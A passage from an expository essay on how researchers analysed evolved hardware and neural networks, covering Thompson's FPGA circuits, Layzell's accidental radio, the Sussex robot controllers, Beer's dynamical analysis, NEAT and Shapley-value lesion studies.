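Popular accounts leave out almost all of this. Science Frontiers (1998), a digest of unusual research, reported that Thompson had no idea how the circuit worked, which was fair at the time. But *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the magazine Elektor written long after the analysis, still uses it as an example of a circuit that people cannot fully understand, and adds that such a circuit may be impossible to verify fully. The claim about understanding is true because it says "fully", but Thompson and Layzell had explained how the output follows from the oscillations in part A, and had shown that one kind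 of failure was very unlikely, without a complete account of the circuit.

The grey cells have suffered a similar exaggeration. Davidson wrote that the circuit "stopped working" if Thompson disconnected them, which overstates what happened with most of them. (He also counted five grey cells on top of the 32, while Thompson gave 32 as the total.)

Much of the circuit's opacity was therefore not inherent, and what remains unexplained also seems to be a measurement problem. The suspected effect is inside a packaged chip, where probes either can't reach it or disturb what they measure. Nothing Thompson and Layzell found suggests that better instruments would fail to detect it.

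### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell had already started building the Evolvable Motherboard, which was easier to probe. It was a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement, and he designed it to allow measurements at any point in the circuit. He used it to try to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors.

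When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution made no progress, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. A circuit received a bonus for a frequency close to the target and for keeping that frequency steady over 20 samples taken in two milliseconds. The bonus applied only above 60 Hz, so that a circuit could not get it by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the mains.

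Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he saw weak signals whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating their own oscillations. The radio waves happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

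Bird and Layzell traced the radio's aerial to the copper tracks on the circuit board. The tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which let the circuit respond to very faint signals. In a simple test that supported this explanation, the circuit's output voltage rose and stayed up when someone brought a hand close to it, and fell again if the person was earthed. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Jon Bird's guess that "one sudden key mutation" had made the reception possible. Layzell told Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor".

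The circuit is one of the better-explained products of this research, although Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, wrote that it had "stunned engineers". Bird and Layzell identified where the signal came from, what served as the aerial, and which feature of the fitness measure rewarded picking the signal up. The genuine oscillators got much less attention, and nobody could say exactly how they worked. Thompson had once evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast waves of nearly equal frequency, but Layzell's group probed a typical oscillator and found that it did not work this way. Replacing its transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Simulations that included the expected stray capacitance failed to oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but each was sealed inside an integrated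 circuit, so the analysts could not probe everything even on a board built for measurement.

Evolved circuits came to depend on various things around them. One worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because it used the instrument as a path to 0 volts. Layzell supported this explanation with a simulation of the circuit, which worked once he added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope. Other circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell could restart them with the iron on or off by reloading the design, but only if the switches closed in the original order, which suggests that the circuits relied on charge left by that sequence. Taubes reports that one of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on the computer running the evolution, and failed in a public demonstration when Thompson made a small change to the program.

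In all these cases, a complete list of parts and connections did not fully describe what made the circuit work. A simulation based on that list can include only the physics its programmer thought of. Bird and Layzell noted that engineers could restrict the search to make the circuits "more transparent", but would then lose whatever advantages the unconventional designs had. Thompson instead tried to remove the dependence on surroundings by testing each design on five chips from different factories, at different temperatures, so that a design relying on one chip's quirks would score badly. Layzell worried that this would also stop evolution from finding useful physical effects.

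### Attempts on modern chips

Few people could repeat the experiment afterwards, because Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit in those chips did, but manufacturers later kept this information secret, and an experimenter who does not know what the bits do cannot safely evolve them. Such experiments became possible again after hobbyists and researchers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented their results in 2015.

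Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve clockless circuits in a block of 96 cells. They first checked whether supposedly identical chips still differed, and found that the same hand-made oscillator ran at between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz on four of them, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate, a task that Thompson had set before the tone discriminator. The circuit reached the highest possible score in about 75 generations, although its pulse rate varied by up to 100 Hz.

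This circuit depended even more on its chip and temperature than Thompson's did. It produced no output on two other chips and ran at about 30 kHz on a third. Heating its own chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously until the output stopped, but the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, it produced no output for several minutes, until it warmed up. Whitley and colleagues did not explain these effects and wrote that more work was needed to understand "how and why" they occur.

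They were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator when they wrote. Another group succeeded the following year. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a repeat of Thompson's experiment on an iCE40, using a method that loads more than 130 times as many designs per second as earlier attempts did. The earlier project *Evolution in Materio* had evolved a discriminator between 100 Hz and 5 kHz in a physical material instead of an FPGA, though some attempts failed. These results show that evolution can solve the task without the XC6216, but they can't show which effect timed Thompson's pulses, because a new circuit on a different chip may use different physics.

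Nobody appears to have analysed the 2022 circuit the way Thompson and Layzell analysed theirs. Later researchers have mostly looked for more efficient ways to produce such circuits. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) objects that an evolutionary search has to repeat its full computation for every circuit, and instead trains a neural network to configure the logic gates.

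## Evolved robot controllers analysed at Sussex and by Randall Beer

Inman Harvey's remark that nobody can analyse how evolved robots work seems inconsistent with his own research. In 1992 and 1993 he and two Sussex colleagues, Dave Cliff and Phil Husbands, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot and then worked out how several of them did it. About ten years later Randall Beer, at Case Western Reserve University, published a detailed mathematical analysis of another evolved network. All of these networks had 16 units or fewer.

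### Why the Sussex group chose evolution

The Sussex group turned to evolution because they expected hand design to fail. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) argued in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* that the number of possible interactions in a robot's controller can rise much faster than the number of parts. Four parts can interact in six pairs, for example, and ten parts in 45. Parts also affect each other through the outside world, since when one part changes how the wheels move, it changes what the sensors pick up next. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had coped with this by building one simple behaviour at a time, testing it thoroughly and adding the next on top. Harvey and colleagues thought that even this approach was probably near its limits. They proposed scoring robots on their behaviour and letting evolution design the wiring.

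That argument is about inventing a mechanism, and people who can't invent one may still be able to understand it once it exists. But in July 1992 Harvey and colleagues wrote that although networks with feedback are harder to analyse than networks without it, with evolution "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works" if someone can judge how well the robot behaves. They printed one evolved network and compared it to a bowl of spaghetti.

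By December the same three researchers were arguing against their July suggestion that nobody might need to understand evolved networks. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) described analysis as "an essential step" away from treating such networks as "magical black boxes". They did not claim in either paper that evolved networks could not be understood.

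### How controller C1 finds the middle of a room

The robot was a simulated version of a real one at Sussex. It had two drive wheels, four whiskers, two bumpers and two light sensors. Each wheel could stop or run forwards or backwards at half or full speed. The robot moved in an empty circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. Evolution set how the network was wired, where the light sensors pointed and how wide their view was.

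A robot scored by staying near the centre. If r(t) is its position relative to the centre at time t, its score was:

E = Σ exp(−s|r(t)|²)

The robot scored 1 for each moment at the exact centre and less further out, and the constant s was large enough that it scored nothing near the walls. The formula had no term for light. Each genotype had eight tests from random starting positions, and only its lowest score counted, so one lucky run could not raise a poor design's score.

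Cliff and colleagues evolved eight populations of 60 genotypes each for 100 generations, which took about a day per population on a 1992 workstation. In batches like this, three to five populations usually made only moderate progress. The two most successful populations produced controllers C1 and C2.

C1 had 15 units: six for the touch sensors, two for the light sensors, four for the motors and three "hidden" units in between. Each unit summed its inputs and a little random noise, then output half the total, up to a maximum of 1. If its inputs were strong enough, it could also send a veto, which silenced the ordinary output of any unit that received it.

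The wiring diagram alone did not show how C1 worked. Cliff and colleagues first deleted units that could not affect the robot's behaviour, such as unit 0, which received signals but sent none. They suspected that many of these units had been useful in earlier generations. They then recorded the activity of every unit while the robot moved, and crossed out those that stayed inactive or dealt only with collisions, which left eleven. Later researchers made this pruning more systematic by removing units in many combinations and calculating how much each one contributed to the behaviour.

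Noise still made the recordings hard to interpret, so they switched off the noise inside the network, which biologists cannot do in an animal. The robot performed nearly as well, and its path now had clear phases.

Three of the eleven remaining units began as inputs for touch sensors. The program that created the first random networks gave each touch sensor its own unit, but other units could also connect to that unit. When the robot is not touching anything, the unit responds only to those other connections. Unit 2, attached to the front right whisker, had come to receive signals from a light-sensor unit and had become the most important switch in the controller. The original labels would have misled anyone looking for that switch, so Cliff and colleagues dropped them and redrew the network according to what each unit did.

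The left wheel's speed is the output of unit 11 minus that of unit 12, and the right wheel's speed is the output of unit 13 minus that of unit 14. The table shows how these four outputs produce each movement.

| Phase | Unit 11 | Unit 12 | Unit 13 | Unit 14 | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | half forwards | stopped | tight turn |
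| Brief transition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | stopped | half forwards | tight turn the other way |
| Second approach | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | half forwards | full forwards | wide turn |
| Spin | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | half backwards | half forwards | spin on the spot |

A robot by the wall gets the most light when it faces the centre, because its view is then mostly white floor and ceiling. Strong light activates unit 2, which vetoes unit 12, so only the left wheel runs and the robot turns until it faces the nearby wall. The light drops, unit 2 switches off, and unit 12 switches on and activates units 13 and 14. This turns the robot sharply away from the wall. The light returns, unit 2 vetoes unit 12 again, and unit 14 switches off. But unit 13 excites itself and stays on, so both wheels now run forwards and the robot curves towards the centre. There the black walls fill more of its view, so the light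 drops, unit 2 stops vetoing unit 12, and the robot spins.

Unit 11 sometimes cuts out briefly during the spin, which makes the robot drift. The light is almost the same over a fairly large area around the centre, so drifting helps by making the robot more likely to cross the exact middle. If the robot drifts too far out, it goes back to the wide turn.

This account seems to cover everything C1 did without noise. With noise, unit 13 could switch on or off at random, so the robot sometimes alternated between its two kinds of approach, but unit 2 still controlled the change from approaching to spinning.

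The group also explained mathematically how a unit keeps itself active. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, found that nearly all their successful networks had at least one unit with three or more excitatory feedback loops. If such a unit has an output of x, three loops bring back 3x, and the unit halves this to 1.5x. Its output therefore grows by half in each cycle until it reaches the maximum of 1, and random noise is enough to start this growth. With only two loops, the output would stay at x unless noise pushed it up or down. The group calculated that a unit with three loops would almost certainly reach the maximum within 40 cycles, which is no longer than one step of the robot's movement.

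Switching off noise would have been a mistake when analysing another network in the same paper, which controlled a robot with only touch sensors. One unit's inputs added up to about 1.35, giving an output of about 0.67, almost exactly the level at which the right wheel changed from half to full speed. Noise moved the output back and forth across this level, so the robot alternated between going straight and circling, which kept it away from the walls for longer. Without noise, the alternation would disappear, and an analyst might conclude that the unit ran the wheel at a constant speed.

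### C2 does the same job differently

C2 also took the robot to the centre and kept it there, but it drove backwards and finished by circling tightly instead of spinning. Its light sensors pointed 60 degrees either side of straight ahead, compared with 6 degrees for C1's. C2 had 16 units, and the same kind of pruning again left eleven that mattered. One unit that received light signals could only send vetoes, and its inputs never got strong enough to trigger one, so C2 steered using only its right light sensor.

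Cliff and colleagues simplified C2 further by looking for units that only relayed a signal from one unit to another. Because a unit halves its input, a relay works like a connection of strength 0.5 with an extra delay. Two parallel connections work like one of strength 2. The simplified diagram showed that C2 depended on unit 1. With enough light on the right sensor, unit 1 vetoed unit 15 and the robot turned tightly. Near the centre, the light stayed strong enough to sustain the turn. Anywhere else, turning reduced the light and ended the veto, so the robot went straight again, with short bursts of turning, until it reached the centre.

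Both populations started from random genotypes and evolved under the same fitness measure, so C1 and C2 show that one task can produce quite different mechanisms. Gradient-trained networks can also solve the same arithmetic task with two different algorithms. Cliff and colleagues thought C1 looked a little like one of Brooks's layered designs, because unit 2 let the approach behaviour override the spin. In nearly all the networks they analysed, however, they found no clearly identifiable structure, and they gave C2 as an example. Studying only C1 could therefore have given the false impression that evolved controllers tend to have layers.

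An explanation of one evolved network is therefore weak evidence about how others work, even when the networks behave alike. The methods generalised much better, since researchers could understand both controllers using the same recording and pruning.

Both explanations involve the arena as well as the network. C1 and C2 evolved in an arena of fixed proportions, and the amount of light near the centre depended on the height of the walls relative to the width of the floor. In a differently shaped room, the same network might stop in the wrong place. Thompson's tone discriminator similarly depended on its surroundings, but with C1 and C2 the analysts could see exactly how.

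### Explaining a network by its dynamics

The Sussex group regarded its networks as dynamical systems rather than as devices that compute with representations, although much of its account of C1 still assigns functions to individual units. Beer took the dynamical view further. In a 2002 talk, *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, he compared his method to physicists' use of frictionless planes. No experiment could yet study an animal's brain, body and surroundings at once, so he wanted to begin with "frictionless brains", simple models in which he could study all three.

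His networks are continuous-time recurrent neural networks. "Recurrent" means that signals can travel in loops, and "continuous-time" means that activity changes smoothly instead of in steps. The activity yᵢ of neuron i obeys this equation:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The term −yᵢ pulls the neuron's activity back towards zero. The sum adds the signals from other neurons. The function σ keeps each signal between 0 and 1, and the signal is then multiplied by the strength of its connection, wⱼᵢ. The bias θⱼ sets how active neuron j must be to send a strong signal, and the gain gⱼ sets how sharply the signal rises. Iᵢ is any input from a sensor, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds.

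Under this equation, even a single neuron that excites itself can keep a record of a past input. Suppose τ and g are 1, the connection strength is 10, the bias is −5 and there is no sensor input. If y is exactly 5, the neuron sends itself a signal of 10 × 0.5 = 5, which cancels the pull towards zero, so y stays at 5. Otherwise, y settles at about 0.07 if it starts below 5 and at about 9.93 if it starts above 5. These two resting values are attractors, states that the system returns to after a small push. A steady input of 2 removes the lower attractor, so y must rise, and if the input then stops, y settles near 9.93 and stays there. The lower attractor vanishes when the input passes about 1.81, and such a change in the set of attractors is called a bifurcation.

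The state of one neuron is a point on a line, and the state of two is a point on a plane. A network with 14 neurons has a 14-dimensional state space, which nobody can picture, but its attractors and bifurcations still determine where its activity can go. In a moving robot, the sensor inputs keep changing, which moves the attractors, so the network may never reach one.

### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

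In 1996 Beer evolved simulated agents to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving left and right. Each agent had seven distance sensors, each connected to its own neuron. These seven neurons fed five interconnected neurons, which fed two motor neurons. Beer asked whether the agents contained circle and diamond detectors, or used internal representations at all, but he did not yet analyse how they told the shapes apart.

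In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a course paper written at MIT, Fitzpatrick took up these questions with agents that he evolved to the same specification. Every agent he evolved for the task relied on width in some way. Beer's circles were 30 units across, while his diamonds had sides of 30 units and were therefore 30√2, or about 42.4, units across. Fitzpatrick's agent treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond, and a diamond 30 units wide as a circle. Beer had wondered whether the relevant difference was between smooth and pointed shapes. When Fitzpatrick made the two shapes equally wide, he managed to evolve only an agent that worked unreliably.

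He then looked for when and where the agent made its decision. If he swapped the shapes early in the fall, the agent responded to the new shape, but later swaps made no difference. To find which sensors mattered, he let one sensor at a time detect the opposite shape from the rest. Only two of the seven had much effect. The agent responded to the gap between the periods when these two sensors detected the object, and Fitzpatrick could move it gradually from catching to fleeing by changing that gap. He also gave each of the five middle neurons a small push at different moments. For an object that started on the right, only pushes to two of these neurons changed the outcome, and only during a short period. For an object that started on the left, pushes to the mirror-image pair had this effect.

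This is a good explanation of what the agent responds to and when, but Fitzpatrick could not trace how the five neurons turned the gap into a decision. Each neuron was connected to all the others and to every sensor, and each one's activity correlated with the object's width. He also decided against saying that the agent represented the shape, because the supposed representation lasted only briefly and appeared in different neurons depending on where the object fell. He preferred to call it a bifurcation, using the word more loosely than mathematicians do to mean a point where small differences send the agent one way or the other.

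Fitzpatrick thought that Beer's own agent probably used width too, but pointed out that evolution might have produced a different strategy each time. C1 and C2 show that his caution was reasonable.

Beer's full analysis, *The dynamics of active categorical perception in an evolved model agent* (2003), examined the best agent from the circles-and-diamonds task. The agent moved under the falling object, scanned it from side to side, and then either stayed beneath it or moved away. Beer studied this behaviour at three levels: the whole system of network, body and object; how the agent and object affected each other; and the properties of the neurons behind the agent's responses.

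At the first level, the system's state is 16 numbers, one for each of the 14 neurons plus the object's height and its horizontal distance from the agent. Beer found a revealing view that needed only three of them: the height, the distance and the output of neuron 9, one of the five in the middle. He also found that the agent committed to catching or avoiding the object only shortly before it had to act. He concluded that the network by itself "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The distinction arises over time, as the network's activity moves the body and the movement changes what the sensors detect.

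### Whether a dynamical account is enough

Beer explains the agent's behaviour by following how the state of the whole system changes, treating the height of the object in the same way as the activity of a neuron. This is an alternative to functional decomposition, which involves identifying parts that detect shapes, make a decision or move the agent.

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary published with the analysis, thought it succeeded "brilliantly" as a tool for building intuition. But he worried about whether this kind of explanation would still work for more complicated minds. A child playing the same task as a video game may start to move the wrong way and know at once that she has made a mistake, but be unable to stop herself. A person can read a sign that says not to flush a toilet, understand it, and flush anyway. Clark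 suspected that to explain cases like these, where people act against what they know, an account would need to treat the knowledge as something special, perhaps as a representation of the goal. An account that treats all influences alike might hide the difference between knowledge and the other influences on action.

He made a related point about the late decision. Beer counted a decision as made when the agent could no longer change course, but people often decide something firmly and then change their minds. The agent shows no sign of a judgement apart from its movements, so the only decision anyone can find in it is a commitment to move.

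Clark's argument is persuasive when applied to people, and it would matter for any artificial system whose actions might depart from its judgements. It does not show that Beer failed to explain his agent, which had no such gap. For finding which neurons to alter to make the agent catch diamonds, Fitzpatrick's pushes may be more useful than a map of the whole system's states. But a map can explain why the same neuron matters at one moment and not at another, which a list of each neuron's job would leave out.

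### Later work on small networks

Researchers still use Beer's approach, mostly on networks even smaller than his. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (2023), Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo evolved networks of two to four neurons for pairs of agents that move around a ring. Each agent had to find the other and stay with it, without being misled by a fixed object or a "shadow" that moved with the other agent. Of 300 evolutionary runs, 26 produced a network that still worked in much stricter tests. Seven of these networks made the agents cross paths repeatedly, while nearly all the rest made them cross a few times and then stay close. As with C1 and C2, a single fitness measure produced more than one strategy.

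Earlier agents had often found each other with help from the fixed object or the shadow, so Merritt and colleagues evolved new agents with each sometimes missing. They also noticed that most agents evolved with a coarse simulated time step failed when the step was finer. The successful agents kept their interaction going through network activity that had not settled into an equilibrium, so an analyst who studied only the networks' equilibria would have missed how they did it.

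Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, added physical space, rather than more neurons, to an existing model of a child on a swing. In the original model, a single variable stands for the nervous system. As the connection between sensing and movement gets stronger, the swing goes from coming to rest, to swinging regularly, to moving chaotically, and Pak and colleagues identified the bifurcations where these changes begin. They then spread the nervous system and part of the body along a line, so that signals took time to travel. The swing now needed a stronger connection to get going, because activity leaked away along the line. The new model has infinitely many dimensions, and different points on the line can change their behaviour at different times, so there was no longer a single clear bifurcation to find. Pak and colleagues instead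 summarised the swing's motion by its frequencies. Even with such a simple nervous system, they had to choose which aspect of the behaviour to explain once the model became more realistic.

Differently built networks do sometimes have similar dynamics. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) describes a varied set of recurrent networks trained to remember a value on a circle, such as a compass direction. In every solution, whatever the network's architecture, the activity settled onto a set of states and then changed only slowly along it. This is consistent with the comparison of C1 and C2, because remembering a direction requires a nearly stable state for each possible direction. The task of C1 and C2 constrains the network's internal activity far less, since a robot can reach the middle of a room in many ways.

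## Finding what each part of an evolved network does by removing parts

Lesioning, like the clamping Thompson used on his tone discriminator, is unreliable when parts back each other up or cancel each other out, because removing one part then reveals nothing or suggests that the wrong part is responsible. Both arrangements occur in evolved networks, even in some with fewer than 20 neurons.

### How NEAT grows a network

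Many neuroevolution programs evolve only the weights of a network, so a person decides how many nodes it has and how they connect. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin developed NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves the layout as well. NEAT made complexification, which means starting with small networks and adding to them, a standard technique. Stanley (2004) explains in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* that starting small helps because a difficult task may need a network with many connections, and evolution may never find the right values for all of them at once.

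Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002) describes NEAT, a method that starts with a population of networks in which every input connects directly to the outputs. Two kinds of mutation then add structure. One joins two unconnected nodes with a connection of random weight, and the other splits an existing connection. To split a connection of weight 0.7 from a sensor to a motor, for example, NEAT disables it, inserts a new node, and gives the connection into the node a weight of 1 and the connection out of it a weight of 0.7. The network behaves almost as it did before, and later mutations can adjust the new weights. The disabled connection stays in the genotype and may become active again in a later generation.

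Growth causes two problems. First, parents with different layouts are hard to combine, so NEAT gives each new connection a serial number. If both parents have a connection with the same number, they inherited it from the same ancestor, and the child takes either version. Unmatched connections come from the fitter parent. Second, a new node or connection usually lowers fitness until evolution has tuned its weights. NEAT therefore sorts similar networks into species and divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. A new layout then competes mainly with others like it, which gives it time to improve.

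Stanley and Miikkulainen tested these features by removing them from NEAT one at a time, on the task of balancing two poles on a moving cart. Full NEAT tried 3,600 networks on average before it found a solution. Without mating it needed 5,557, and with random starting layouts it needed 23,033. When they turned off growth and gave every network ten hidden nodes, NEAT failed in 80 per cent of runs. They could therefore say what each part of the search procedure contributed, as designers usually can, but they had no such account of each network it produced.

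A connection in one of these networks is there because it helped an ancestor, but the network's other parts may have changed since then. In one pole-balancing run, a mutation in the 21st generation linked the long pole's angle sensor to a hidden node that had previously received only the cart's position. Fitness jumped because the network could now combine the two measurements, a function nobody had planned for that node.

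Starting with a small network also doesn't guarantee that the final one will be as small as possible. A network needs only one hidden node to compute "exclusive or", which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. NEAT solved this problem in all 100 runs, but it found the one-node solution in only 22 of them, and the average solution had 2.35 hidden nodes. An addition can be useful merely because it makes up for an earlier bad one, which makes the wiring harder to explain. Stanley and Miikkulainen's argument that NEAT's additions are "always justified", because only useful ones survive, doesn't rule this out.

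### Command neurons in foraging agents

Eytan Ruppin's group in Israel evolved larger networks than the Sussex group had, fixing the number of neurons and evolving the weights. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (1999), Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin used networks of 15 to 50 neurons to control a simulated agent on a walled grid. Poison was scattered everywhere, and food lay only in one corner. The agent could sense whether there was something on its own square or the three squares ahead, but could tell food from poison only when standing on it. It had 150 steps, and its fitness was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, divided by the amount of food available.

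The best agents switched between two ways of moving. When exploring, an agent walked in straight lines and ignored anything to the side. When grazing, it turned to check nearby items and stayed in a small area. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped neurons on or off and found that a single one controlled the switch. The agent explored wherever it was when this "command neuron" was clamped on, and grazed when the neuron was clamped off. Biologists had already found command neurons in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals.

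Some agents had a position sensor and others did not. In both kinds, the command neuron was mostly silent inside the food zone and active outside it, so a map of its activity suggested that it recognised a place. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then moved the food, which revealed two mechanisms that the activity map alone could not distinguish. Agents with the position sensor went on grazing in the old corner and scored almost nothing, while the others found the new food zone and grazed there. In agents without the sensor, the neuron was responding to meals. Eating silenced it, and after about five steps on average it switched itself back on. These agents therefore grazed as long as they kept finding food and explored when they stopped finding it.

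They also measured how good their explanation was by using a simple rule to set the state of the command neuron in one of these agents. Eating always switched the neuron off, and at each later step it came back on with probability *p* if the agent sensed a wall and *q* if it did not. With the best values, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, the agent's fitness was 0.39, about 7 per cent below the 0.42 of the best evolved agent. The rest of the network still ran as it had evolved, so the rule describes only the command neuron.

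Aharonov-Barki and colleagues concluded that evolved networks are "relatively tractable" to analyse. They had good evidence for this, but the agent they described in detail had a remarkably simple network, and they said that others might be far more complex. When they put the food in the middle of the arena, agents evolved to search along diagonals. These agents also seemed to switch between modes, but no single neuron controlled the switch.

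Even in the simple network, removing one part at a time missed what some neurons did together. Holding any single neuron other than the command neuron at its average activity made no significant difference to the agent's fitness. But the other neurons between the sensors and motors together supplied the irregular signals that switched the command neuron back on after a meal, so the agent's memory depended on them as a group.

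Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, sounded less confident, and called understanding even small and fully transparent agents "a very difficult" task. He pointed out that removing one part at a time misses interactions between parts and does not give numbers that predict the effect of several parts failing together. His group had written a program that learned how much each neuron contributed from many experiments that each damaged several neurons. It accurately predicted the effects of new combinations of damage in the foraging agents. It was less successful with more complex controllers, whose behaviour the group could predict only by also measuring the contributions of particular sets of neurons.

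A small network may not divide into parts with clear roles either. Ruppin's review describes networks of three to five neurons that other researchers evolved to produce a walking rhythm. The researchers could divide some of these networks into groups of neurons with clear roles, but not some of the five-neuron ones. They could still describe how the activity of those networks changed over time, as Beer did for the circles-and-diamonds agent.

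### Sharing credit between parts

In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues used a more principled method from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Keinan and colleagues treated the neurons as the members and the network's score as the earnings.

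To calculate a neuron's Shapley value, imagine starting with every neuron disabled and restoring them one at a time in some order. Each neuron gets credit for the change in the score when it is restored. The Shapley value is the neuron's average credit over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of neurons, R is one of the n! orders, S_R is the set of neurons restored before neuron i in that order, and v(S) is the network's score with only the neurons in S working. Neurons that play interchangeable roles get equal values, and a neuron that never changes the score gets 0. If the network scores 0 with no neurons working, the values add up to the score of the intact network.

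Suppose neurons A and B back each other up, so the network scores 100 if either works and 0 if neither does. Removing only one leaves the score at 100, so single lesions give each neuron a contribution of 0, even though removing both lowers the score to 0. Another method is to add the neurons one at a time and average each neuron's contribution over the two possible orders. The first neuron added raises the score by 100 and the second adds nothing, so each neuron's average is 50.

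The table compares this pair with a second pair in which the network needs both neurons to score at all.

| | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both | 100 | 100 |
| Score with only one | 100 | 0 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 100 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction | −100 | +100 |

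Single lesions undercount the first pair's contribution and overcount the second's, where the two losses add up to twice the network's score. The Shapley values always add up to the network's score, but they are the same for both pairs even though the neurons interact in opposite ways. The last row shows this difference. It is what the pair contributes together minus what each neuron contributes when the other is missing. It is negative when the neurons duplicate each other and positive when they do more together than separately.

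An equal split is a reasonable convention for the second pair, as it is for two switches in series with a lamp, but it adds no information about the wiring.

### A Space Invaders player with 19 neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions on a network that NEAT had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen, shooting descending aliens and dodging their fire. A separate network compressed each picture of the screen into six numbers. The evolved network received these numbers for two pictures at a time so that it could detect which way the shots were moving. It had 12 input neurons, one hidden neuron, six output neurons for the possible actions, and 51 working connections.

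Fakhar and Hilgetag chose the best network from 32 evolutionary runs. It had scored 1,300 during evolution but averaged only 337 when they tested it over many games. Random play averages 148 and human players about 1,650. The network scored 175 when they fed it noise instead of the game, so it was making some use of its input, but it played poorly.

They first removed each neuron separately, by disabling all its connections, and then cut each connection separately. They ran 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. Removing either of two input neurons did serious damage. Removing most of the others, including neuron 0, an output neuron with 11 connections, did almost none. But when they cut single connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage, even though removing the whole neuron also removes that connection.

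Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", so the gun does nothing when neuron 0 is more active than the other outputs. Input neuron −4 tends to switch it on. Neuron 0 also has an inhibitory connection to itself, so whenever it becomes active it reduces its own activity, and another output can take over. The table shows what happens when these two connections are present or cut.

| | Input from −4 present | Input from −4 cut |
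|---|---|---|
| Self-connection present | plays normally | plays normally |
| Self-connection cut | keeps choosing "no action" | plays normally |

Cutting only the self-connection leaves nothing to suppress neuron 0, and the player sits still too often. Removing the whole neuron also removes the input that the self-connection was counteracting, so play continues as before. Neurologists have seen similar effects in animals and patients, where a second brain injury partly reverses the harm done by the first. The best-known case is the Sprague effect, first described in cats.

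Fakhar and Hilgetag found this mechanism using Shapley values. The self-connection had a high positive value and the input from −4 had a large negative one. That input had seemed unimportant in single lesions, because cutting it alone changes nothing. To see where the two values come from, suppose for simplicity that getting stuck on "no action" lowers the score by 100 points and that no other connections matter. Restoring the input first lowers the score by 100, and restoring the self-connection then raises it by 100. In the opposite order, neither step changes the score. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection's value is +50 and the input's is −50.

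The same analysis also ranked neuron 0 as the most influential. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection. This explanation is less convincing than their account of the connections, because removing neuron 0 always removes the self-connection and the harmful input together.

They also measured how much each single lesion changed the pattern of correlations between neurons. The lesions that changed it most also tended to hurt the score most, which appeared to confirm the single-lesion ranking. But the size of the change had no relation to the Shapley values, so the two single-lesion measures may have agreed because they share a flaw.

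The network would work just as well without the input from −4, but evolution kept that input and added a self-connection to cancel it. An engineer would understand the purpose of the self-connection only after noticing that it corrects a fault elsewhere in the network.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of present and absent parts, and N parts have 2^N combinations. The 19 neurons have 524,288 and the 51 connections have more than two quadrillion, and scoring each combination takes several games. Fakhar and Hilgetag instead sampled 1,000 orderings of the parts, which required testing about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. They used only 100 orderings to study pairs of connections, and acknowledged that their threshold for an important interaction was arbitrary. Sampling gives estimates, which may be poor if a rare combination matters a great deal.

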